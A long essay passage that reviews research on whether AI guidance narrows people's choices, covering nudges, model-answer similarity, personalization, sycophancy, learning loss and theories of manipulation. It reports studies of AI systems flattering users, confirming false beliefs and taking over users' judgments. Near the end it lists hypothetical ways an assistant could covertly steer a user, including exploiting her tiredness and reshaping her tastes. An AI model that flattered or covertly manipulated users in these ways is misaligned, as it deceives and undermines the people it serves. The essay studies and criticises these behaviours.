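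Many people keep a default for years. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) studied automatic enrollment in retirement plans at three large firms. At first, about 80% of participants kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, and about half still did after three years. But automatic enrollment may add much less to people's wealth than this suggests. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and other coauthors, 2024) accounts for employees who change jobs and often withdraw their savings when they leave, and estimates that automatic enrollment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income.

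### How strong other nudges are

Most nudges have less effect than a pension default. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile of people who had not been nudged. Maier and colleagues replied the same year that researchers are more likely to publish studies of nudges that work. After correcting for this, they found an average effect of 0.04, with a range of plausible values that included zero. They also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

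DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided selective publication by collecting every trial from two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Across these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to selective publication. The government trials mostly changed letters and other messages, and hardly any changed a default.

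Suppose an assistant nudged Lena toward the conventional option in fifty decisions. If each nudge had the average effect from the government trials (1.4 percentage points), fewer than one of the fifty decisions would turn out differently on average. If each had the effect of the pension default (49 points), about 25 would. Across 100 million people, even the weaker nudge could change 1.4 million people's choices. But if 30% of people would have chosen the unusual option without the nudge, 28.6% still would with it.

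So the evidence on nudges in general doesn't show that most people go along with steering. Critics need evidence that an AI assistant works more like a pension default, for example because it acts unless the user objects, or that people follow its advice more readily than they follow a government letter.

### How alike the models' answers are

Even strong advice would make people more alike only if they received similar advice. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to dozens of language models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. Identical texts score 1 on this measure, and random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same request scored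 between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. The paper selected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and a typical pair had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, about as high as the least similar models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, but pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all the similarity.

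Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt alone could produce more varied answers. Since neither team collected answers from people, we don't know whether a thousand humans would have come up with more metaphors.

### Advice on love, work and money

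In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems closer to Lena's. They took 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums, including ones about careers and friendship, and had three models choose between two options for each. One person, for example, was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. Across the forums, all three models consistently favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. If people followed this advice, more of them might move away from friends and family. But this uniformity differs from the kind predicted in the narrowing argument, since a model that favors exploration might well tell Lena to go on tour.

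Models also tend to recommend some of the same options. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for five recommendations at a time. AI-related options appeared in nearly every list of subjects to study or startups to found, and in 61% of the lists of careers. Each user would still see other options, but if students everywhere got a list with AI near the top, many might choose the same field.

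*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models' answers with the top human comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum. The human comments used about five times as much language urging action as language validating feelings, while the models used about four times as much validating language as language urging action. Where the commenters most clearly agreed that someone should leave a partner, including in cases of abuse, the models recommended leaving about half as often.

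The models shared a cautious style but often disagreed about what the problem was. When van Nuenen had them sort the posts into 70 categories, all four agreed on only 17.8% of posts. In one of the others, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups said her boyfriend insisted that they spend every weekend with his family. One model classified this as a boundary violation, and the other three each chose a different category that did not imply harm. Two women with the same problem could therefore get different explanations but the same advice, to talk it over. The forum is itself a biased comparison, because its users vote for confident answers and often favor leaving. People who switched from the forum to a chatbot might be replacing one uniform source of advice with another.

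*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying whole lives, although the lives were simulated. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get financial advice. They then simulated people who sent such prompts to GPT-5.2 every year and followed its advice while their incomes and investments rose and fell.

A third of the real respondents owned no stocks, but nearly everyone in the simulation owned some. In every age group, more than 20% of the real respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, whereas almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. By the standards of ordinary economic theory, these changes would make people more alike and better off. Someone who cares about Lena's freedom to live unusually might welcome them, because $10,000 would pay for several months on tour.

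However, the simulated people also made the same mistakes as one another. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4% of a person's savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. People following the researchers' economic model would have spent their savings faster. If everyone followed GPT-5.2's advice, a whole generation might live more frugally in old age than necessary. GPT-5.2 relied less on such rules when prompts were more detailed, so some of the uniformity came from how little people had told it.

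### What personalization changes

If a model gives people similar advice because it knows little about them, giving it more information should make its advice less similar. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this with AI agents, which act for a user instead of only advising. In one experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 movies, books or podcasts. A generic agent then picked the same number of items without any information about the person, while a personalized agent used a summary of that person's ChatGPT history. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the people's own, in standard deviations.

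| Agent | How unusual the choices were compared with other people's | Spread across genres | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalized | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent picked popular titles for everyone but chose a wider range than people chose for themselves. The personalized agent picked less popular titles, but they were more alike. In an earlier experiment, agents chose between pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. Both kinds of agent favored popular pages, the generic one over 2.5 times as strongly. Personalization again reduced the range of topics more.

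These results support Sunstein's view that personalization can keep people different from one another. But with most of the personalized agents, people whose own choices were more unusual or varied were generally no more likely to get such choices from their agents. An agent given someone's earlier choices in the same category reflected these differences better, but it narrowed that person's range further.

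An assistant's memory can also narrow the answers one person gets. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tests from real conversations. In each test, a model answered an open-ended question ten times, with or without a memory system that had stored the user's past preferences. The questions related to those preferences but concerned a new situation, so many different answers would have been reasonable. With memory, a standard measure of variety fell by about a third. In about 34% of the tests, all ten answers were effectively the same, compared with 6% without memory. Giving the model the entire conversation history did not reduce variety on average, which suggests that much of the loss came from how memory systems select and condense that history.

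Lena's assistant might keep suggesting folk festivals because she once said she liked them, while her bandmate's keeps suggesting jazz clubs. Their evenings would still differ, but each person's would be less varied than before. This is closer to losing options than to becoming like other people, even if every venue in town stays open. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a mathematical model of people writing with AI. The AI models all settle on one shared norm unless they are personalized, in which case each writer and their AI settle on a separate norm.

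Personalization can also sort people into groups. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four leading models to advise job candidates who differed only in gender. The models told women to aim for lower salaries than men. They gave more weight to flexibility, caregiving and wellbeing when advising women, and to pay, mobility and advancement when advising men. If people followed this advice, careers would become more alike within each gender and more different between them. A single measure of variety across the whole population could fail to show this.

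Some differences in advice come from users. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended putting more savings into diversified stock funds in response to men's prompts than to women's. About two-thirds of the gap remained when the researchers gave both sets of prompts the same gender label, so that part came from what people had written. The rest appeared when they changed only the label. A developer could remove the label's effect without making the advice less responsive to what people say about themselves.

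### Defaults for the agents themselves

In the movie experiment, Matz and colleagues also had ChatGPT reorder the lists that people browsed, using either a generic or a personal ranking. The order had almost no effect on how unusual or varied people's choices were, but letting an agent choose for them had a much bigger effect. So someone who ignores an assistant's ranking might still end up with a more typical collection if they tell the assistant to "just pick ten".

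Shops can also nudge the agents. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery store, where the agents bought one of two products in each of six categories. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time, by design. When the store preselected it, they took it about 92% of the time, or 86% if the models were set to reason at length first. When the store labeled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, they took it 96% of the time, or 98% with more reasoning. The agents were more susceptible to these nudges than the people in the original human experiment.

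The models differed, however. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%. The agents had little reason to reject the preselected products, because they were told only that the user was cooking for friends. If Lena had told her agent that she was vegetarian, it might have rejected a preselected sausage. But people who delegate their shopping may not bother to state many preferences. If a store preselected the same products for all of them, their baskets could become more alike, even with personal agents.

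### When guidance widens choice

Some of this evidence shows that guidance can add to people's options. The default that Madrian and Shea studied got many people to join a pension plan they had not been saving in. Matz and colleagues' personalized agents found movies and books less popular than the ones people picked for themselves. Streaming recommendations led Ellie House, the journalist in Brown's example, to discover something about herself.

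A large experiment suggests that recommendations can help people discover more while making their choices more alike. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied more than a million users of a North American retailer's website, some of whom saw recommendations based on what similar customers had bought or viewed. The recommendations helped people explore new products and could make an individual's purchases more varied, but similar people tended to explore the same products, so the store's overall sales became more concentrated.

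The assistant in the earlier example fits this pattern, because it tells Lena about forty unfamiliar careers but ranks them the same way for everyone. It would do well in a survey that asked users whether they had discovered anything new, so a researcher would also have to check whether they had all discovered the same thing.

### From similar answers to similar lives

Similar advice can also move people in the same direction without making them more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers about real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed AI-written text. Those who had a conversation gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The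 shift had almost disappeared by the next task.

Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the participants' values or their advice had converged, though with only 200 participants, the study might have missed some convergence. A shift that moves everybody by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, but it can still reduce the number of people who choose an unusual life, as in the earlier illustration of a small, uniform drop in people's wish to tour. The models' tilt toward personal interests is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found, and if it lasted, it could change what large numbers of people do.

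None of these studies measured whether people who use AI for guidance end up living more alike. To find out, researchers could randomly assign graduates to different assistants and record their jobs, homes, relationships and use of time ten years later. They would have to compare both how varied the lives in each group were and how well those lives went on average. One simple measure of variety is the chance that two people picked at random from the same group lead the same kind of life. In the earlier illustration with weak information (r = 0.2), that chance is about 52% if people follow their own hunches and 77% if they all follow the optimizer.

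Assigning whole towns would be better than assigning individuals, because one person's choice can affect another's options, as with the venues that close when few people tour. Each town would then provide only one measurement of variety, so the study would need many towns. The researchers would also have to record how varied each person's life was, since a personalized assistant might keep neighbors different from one another while each did fewer kinds of things.

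A control group that doesn't use AI would be hard to find. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys in which around half of American and British adults already said they used AI for financial guidance. But a trial could compare three assistants: one that ranks careers by average satisfaction, one that learns about each user, and one that asks questions and leaves the ranking to the user.

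## Whether people follow AI advice and keep their own judgment

Critics of AI guidance assume that people would follow advice from an assistant far more readily than advice in a government letter, while supporters answer that users can always ignore the assistant. The freedom to ignore advice protects people only if they use it and can still make good decisions after years of help.

### A trial of personal advice

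*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 British adults. Each person chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. For the people who got advice, the researchers varied whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete suggestions, and whether they included the person's own details. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said what they had done.

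Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where it also made suggestions. Giving GPT-4o details about the person raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and Luettgau and colleagues think a product that remembers its user over a long period might raise it further. People followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice, but they were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. The rate was also above 60% for the suggestions that a language model had rated as most consequential, hardest to undo and slowest to carry out.

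The trial supports the critics' assumption that people usually go along with advice, but it doesn't show how often the advice changed what they did. If Lena already planned to ask the firm for a later start when her assistant suggested it, she could truthfully say she had followed its advice. To count the decisions that changed, researchers would need a comparison group with the same problems and no adviser. The hobby group had different conversations, so the gap of 16 percentage points between the groups doesn't measure this either. Participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

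*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. That tendency would protect users from an assistant that argued badly, but it would help Lena less against a well-argued recommendation that suits most people rather than her.

### Following advice without ending up happier

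Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Personalized advice left people slightly better off than unpersonalized advice, but no better off than a chat about hobbies.

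There are several reasons people could act on advice without becoming happier. The advice may have been too minor to matter, or may have matched what they would have done anyway. It may have helped some people and hurt others, although 6% to 8% of participants became markedly more depressed or anxious whichever conversation they had. Two or three weeks may also be too short for a benefit to appear. If Lena turned down the job in July to go on tour, she might be tired and short of money in August even if she had made the right choice.

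People who said they had followed the advice did improve more than people who said they hadn't. They also agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale. But the hobby group showed the same pattern. People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better for other reasons. A developer who surveyed only the users who took its advice would conclude that the advice worked. The proposed wellbeing mode, which would learn from follow-up surveys, would have this problem unless the developer also tracked people who had received different advice or none.

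The result also weakens the argument supporters base on the opt-out, which is that users will take good recommendations and refuse bad ones. In this trial, most people took the advice, but on average it had no measurable benefit over a chat about hobbies. It also did no lasting harm, though the researchers had added a filter that blocked harmful replies.

### What people hand over in ordinary use

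In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify and summarize the conversations. The users chose what to discuss, unlike participants in a trial, who discuss what researchers ask them to.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each of these. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives the other two rates of severe potential in this table.

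| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

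The last column includes moderate cases, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In many of these conversations, users asked Claude to judge how they should live. They asked whether a partner was manipulating them, whether they had handled an argument correctly, and what to do next. Claude often gave a judgment without asking what they considered acceptable. Other users had it plan their parenting, finances or medical treatment, and came back for the next instruction. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. Where values were at stake, nearly all users asked for a judgment, and few disputed the one they got.

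So these people had asked Claude to decide for them, rather than being nudged without knowing it. Sunstein thinks people often have good reasons to let someone else decide. Some of these users regretted asking, including several who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then told Claude that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the increase. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

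Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were below average when the conversation contained signs, often including regret, that users' judgments or actions had actually gone wrong. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. A company that relied on user ratings to detect harm would therefore miss harms that users hadn't noticed.

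### What transcripts can't show

Sharma and colleagues explain why potential for harm isn't the same as actual harm by comparing the user to a patient who trusts a doctor. The patient hands over a good deal of power, and whether that is bad depends on what the doctor does with it. The researchers could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Somebody who regretted a breakup six months later probably wouldn't return to tell Claude, so the researchers regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. The classifier also makes mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate and severe are one level apart.

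The rates are per conversation, so we can't turn them into a share of people. Severe potential for distorted beliefs probably doesn't occur at random, but if it did, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of at least one such conversation. If the cases are concentrated among a few users, far fewer people are affected, but repeatedly. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how concentrated the cases are.

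A more basic limit is that the definition covers what happens to a person in a situation, not the person's abilities. A transcript of Lena asking whether to take the job can't show whether she could have worked it out for herself. The study also didn't measure how many options users had or whether their lives were becoming more alike. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about any of the three kinds of narrowing.

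Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of users' conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of these conversations concerned work, and slightly more concerned health. Only 22% of the people asking for guidance mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Advice from Claude might give Lena more to think about if she would otherwise have asked nobody, but less if she would have called her aunt, who once toured with a band.

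Other evidence suggests that many people stay in charge. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study its usage data from April and May 2026 without seeing the conversations themselves. A team at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. More than half of the conversations involved handing over work that would affect other people or be hard to undo, so people often direct how important work is done even when they delegate it. The team also found that correcting Claude often helped people work out what they wanted. However, most of this evidence concerns tasks such as writing or legal questions, where people can review a draft and change it. They have much less to edit when the advice is to leave a partner.

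### Flattery and the loss of a second opinion

An assistant can also weaken people's judgment by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

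Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants received replies that endorsed what they had done, and others received disapproving replies. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum. In the third, they talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's answers compared with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

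| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

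The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The experiments also didn't measure enough to support the word "dependence" in the title. Participants who received endorsement said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions, but nobody checked whether they did, or whether they became less able to manage alone.

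Flattery removes a check on people's thinking, but it doesn't push everyone toward the same life, since a flatterer would praise Lena for touring and her bandmate for quitting. Lena might ask her assistant about the tour to hear the best case against it. If it only repeats her own view in better prose, she may become more confident without learning anything.

Users can try to test an assistant's advice by arguing with it. Anthropic found that people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, more often than in other areas. But Claude was flattering in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. A user who argues with the advice may therefore get agreement and mistake it for evidence that their objection was right.

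### What students lost when the help stopped

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested how students managed schoolwork after the assistant was taken away, which none of the studies above did. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a tutoring version that gave hints their teachers had designed, or only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher.

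All of them then took an exam without help. Students who had practiced with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, but they didn't think they had done worse. Students who had used the tutor, which held back the answers, scored about the same as those without AI, so the harm depended on how the assistant worked.

This is good evidence that people can do better with help while learning less, and that they may not notice. It supports part of Mill's and McCord's argument that judgment needs practice. But it only partly applies to life choices, because the students were learning a new skill. They failed to gain an ability rather than losing one they had. The result therefore seems more relevant to Lena, who is 24 and making her first large decision, than to a 50-year-old who has changed careers twice.

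Mathematics also gives people many similar problems, with answers that a teacher can mark the same day. People make few career decisions, and they may wait ten years to learn how one turned out, if they ever learn. They get little practice at such decisions even without AI, so an assistant that handled one might take little away. But someone with so few chances to learn might be especially badly off if an assistant took most of those chances. Much of people's practice at making decisions may also come from small choices, as Tocqueville thought, and an assistant could take over hundreds of those a year.

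Schools also test students without AI to find out what they can do alone, but an adult may never have to choose a career without an assistant. Lena might still need that skill to judge the assistant's advice.

### Sensible delegation and loss of ability

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a theory of how delegating tasks could turn into dependence. Each time people let an AI do something for them, they practice it a little less, and they notice only the convenience. Past a "surrender threshold", they lose confidence in their own judgment and find it hard to take the task back. Eventually they may reach "preference inversion", experiencing their dependence as a preference.

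The theory separates two things that people could lose. "State bandwidth" is the attention they have for thinking something through at a given moment, and it can recover within hours. "Structural capacity" is the skill itself, which builds up with practice and fades over weeks to years. An evening off may be enough for Lena if she can't think straight after reading forty of her assistant's suggestions today. But if she hasn't weighed a serious decision herself since she was 24, she needs practice, and a button for taking back control won't give her that.

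Margondai and colleagues cite studies from several fields. In one, doctors who had used AI for several months during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths without it. In another, people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory. Margondai and colleagues call this evidence "convergent rather than conclusive" because several studies are correlational and some had not been peer reviewed. None of the skills in these studies is much like deciding how to live. The theory also gives no figure for the threshold, which it predicts will vary between people and tasks.

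An old objection to such worries is that people had similar fears about earlier tools. Plato's Socrates worried that writing would make people forgetful, and later critics worried about printing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues reply that those tools replaced particular functions, such as memory or arithmetic, whereas AI can replace judgment itself. They add that companies often design AI to keep people using it, and that a personalized system learns about its users while they practice less. For a wellbeing optimizer, the point about judgment is the strongest. The point about companies' motives wouldn't apply to a developer that really did reward its AI for leaving people able to manage without it.

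People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and Margondai and colleagues expect this to hold for skills lost through long use of AI. The danger is greatest when there is no time to relearn, as when a pilot's automation fails. Lena usually has weeks to consider a job offer, so she could start thinking for herself again more safely than a pilot could, if she realized she needed to.

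People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By that test, Lena can forget how to compare insurance policies without being disempowered.

Tasks also differ in whether people can check the result without the skill they gave up. A driver who can't read a map still notices when GPS takes her to the wrong town. But if Lena lets an assistant choose her career, she would need some of the same judgment she gave up to notice that it had chosen badly. She can safely delegate a task if she can recognize a bad result and take the task back in time. She often can't do this with a career choice, though she can when she asks for information about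 careers.

Preference inversion is hard to observe because someone who sensibly prefers help and someone who can no longer do without it may describe their situation the same way. An employer or developer could tell them apart by asking both to make a similar decision without help. If Lena did this well and still wanted the assistant to choose her insurance, she would just be delegating.

### From approval to wellbeing

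Developers trained most of the systems in these studies largely to win users' approval, so the results are only indirect evidence about an assistant trained for wellbeing. The finding that GPT-4o's advice didn't improve wellbeing is particularly weak evidence against such an assistant, because GPT-4o wasn't trained on how people's lives went after they received advice. Sharma and colleagues also cite a trial by Kirk and colleagues that found no clear long-term benefit from sustained use. Flattery might become less common. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations in which users pushed back about their relationships, and in tests of relationship advice it flattered users about half as often as the previous version did. Other changes between the versions may have contributed.

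People would probably follow a wellbeing-maximizing AI's advice as readily as they follow advice from today's chatbots, and might do so more readily if the advice were better. Users who had received good advice from an assistant about sleep, savings and arguments would have good reason to trust it about a job. McCord's worry that people stop practicing their own judgment because deferring works would then apply more strongly than it does now. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people with more experience of chatbots were slightly more likely to follow the advice, but this could be because use builds trust or because more trusting people use chatbots more.

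Changing what developers reward might not reduce people's requests for verdicts either. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, on 360 prompts they designed to invite answers that take over a person's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such answers much more or less common. This suggests training for approval isn't the only cause, and part of the demand comes from users. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner wants to be told, and an assistant rewarded for that person's later happiness would have a reason to answer whenever it predicted the answer would help.

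## Where well-meant guidance becomes manipulation

An assistant rewarded for Lena's later happiness would also learn which ways of advising her work best. Some would be good arguments, but another might be to ask about her savings at midnight, when she is already worried about money. Most people would call that manipulation if a car dealer did it, but it is less clear what to call it when the aim is to give her a good life.

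### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Tiredness and a habit of accepting defaults are two such weaknesses. They argue that victims may lose money, but the deeper harm is to their autonomy. By this definition, an assistant that covertly exploited Lena's tiredness to steer her into a job would be manipulating her, even if the job suited her perfectly.

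The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks manipulation works by inducing a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. If the assistant exaggerated how many musicians go bankrupt, it would manipulate Lena even if it saved her from bankruptcy. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, recounts Noggle's survey of rival accounts. Some philosophers define manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. The pressure account would cover an assistant that asked Lena about the contract every morning until she gave in, even though it did so openly.

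In a 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein argues that influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. The book's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* applies this concern about manipulation to choice engines. The chapter adds that an engine might take account of harms to other people, and nudge or even require users to do the same. A user who assumed that such an engine was advising her purely for her own benefit would be wrong about its purpose.

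The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is wrong because it is careless. Manipulators use whatever works, without caring whether the other person sees good reasons, and they need not hide their influence. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites Klenk in arguing that persuasion may use manipulative means even when it is benign or paternalistic.

Klenk's account of manipulation poses the most difficulty for a wellbeing optimizer. Suppose a developer lets the assistant try fifty ways of recommending a job and keeps those that lead to the highest satisfaction scores. The developer might keep a sound argument, but would do so because it raised the scores, which is the same reason they would keep a guilt trip. The developer could avoid the charge of manipulation by also rewarding the assistant when users understood the reasons for a recommendation, but this second goal could conflict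 with users' wellbeing.

None of these accounts depends on who benefits, so well-meant guidance can be manipulative on all four. Whether it is also wrong is a separate question. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of getting children to eat vegetables by promising them a reward later, which few people would condemn. Someone could hold that manipulation always counts against an act but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. That defense is weaker in Lena's case, because she is an adult with weeks to decide and the assistant could tell her what it thinks.

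Manipulation also differs from the third kind of narrowing, in which people become less able to choose otherwise later. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock's reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If the assistant tricked Lena once, she might take the wrong job but still be as good at making decisions as before.

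### Manipulation that nobody planned

Most of these accounts began with human manipulators, who have motives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that might learn to manipulate people even though their designers never intended it. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation could use, and a difficulty with each.

| Feature | Meaning | Difficulty |
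|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | The system may never learn to act on the incentive, or may manipulate without one by imitating people |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned how the influence would serve its objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear how much the person has to know |
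| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | People disagree about what is harmful and what to compare it with |

A researcher can find an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what during training and looking for a path from the system's actions, through the person's state of mind, to its reward. An assistant trained on life-satisfaction ratings has such a path, because anything that changes Lena's expectations can change her rating. A program that chooses math exercises to improve students' results also has one, and it would be useless if it didn't change what they believed. An incentive to influence people is therefore a reason to check a system, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

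An AI system can have intent in this sense without having a mind. Suppose the assistant listed the job first, found that Lena ignored the order, and switched to reminding her of her rent. That would suggest the influence was systematic rather than accidental. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that current AI systems are not moral agents, so they can't literally respect or disrespect anyone. But there are still norms for how these systems ought to be, and the people who design and use them have a duty to uphold those norms. A developer couldn't excuse the assistant's behavior by saying nobody meant it.

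Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When people know about an influence, they call it persuasion if people meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. "Coercion" seems too strong, since someone could notice an unwelcome sales pitch and walk away. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

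Whether manipulation has to involve harm matters most when the guidance is benevolent. Carroll and colleagues mention that paternalistic nudges, such as registering people as organ donors unless they opt out, might be "beneficial manipulations". One could reply that even these nudges do harm, because they take the place of the person's own deliberation. If a definition required harm and measured it by life satisfaction, an AI that maximizes wellbeing would almost never count as manipulative, because it would choose only influences that it expected to make people more satisfied with their lives.

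### Six ways of steering Lena

Suppose the assistant predicts that Lena would be happier at the firm, and suppose it is right. It could steer her there in any of these ways:

- It tells her that it recommends the job and gives true reasons.
- It lists the job first, without saying why.
- It tells her that it will send her acceptance on the last day of the month unless she cancels.
- It leaves the tour off a list headed "Your options".
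- It waits until she is tired and anxious about money, then raises the job.
- Over eight months, it shapes her tastes. It suggests podcasts by people who love their office jobs and plays her fewer live recordings. She enjoys most of what it picks.

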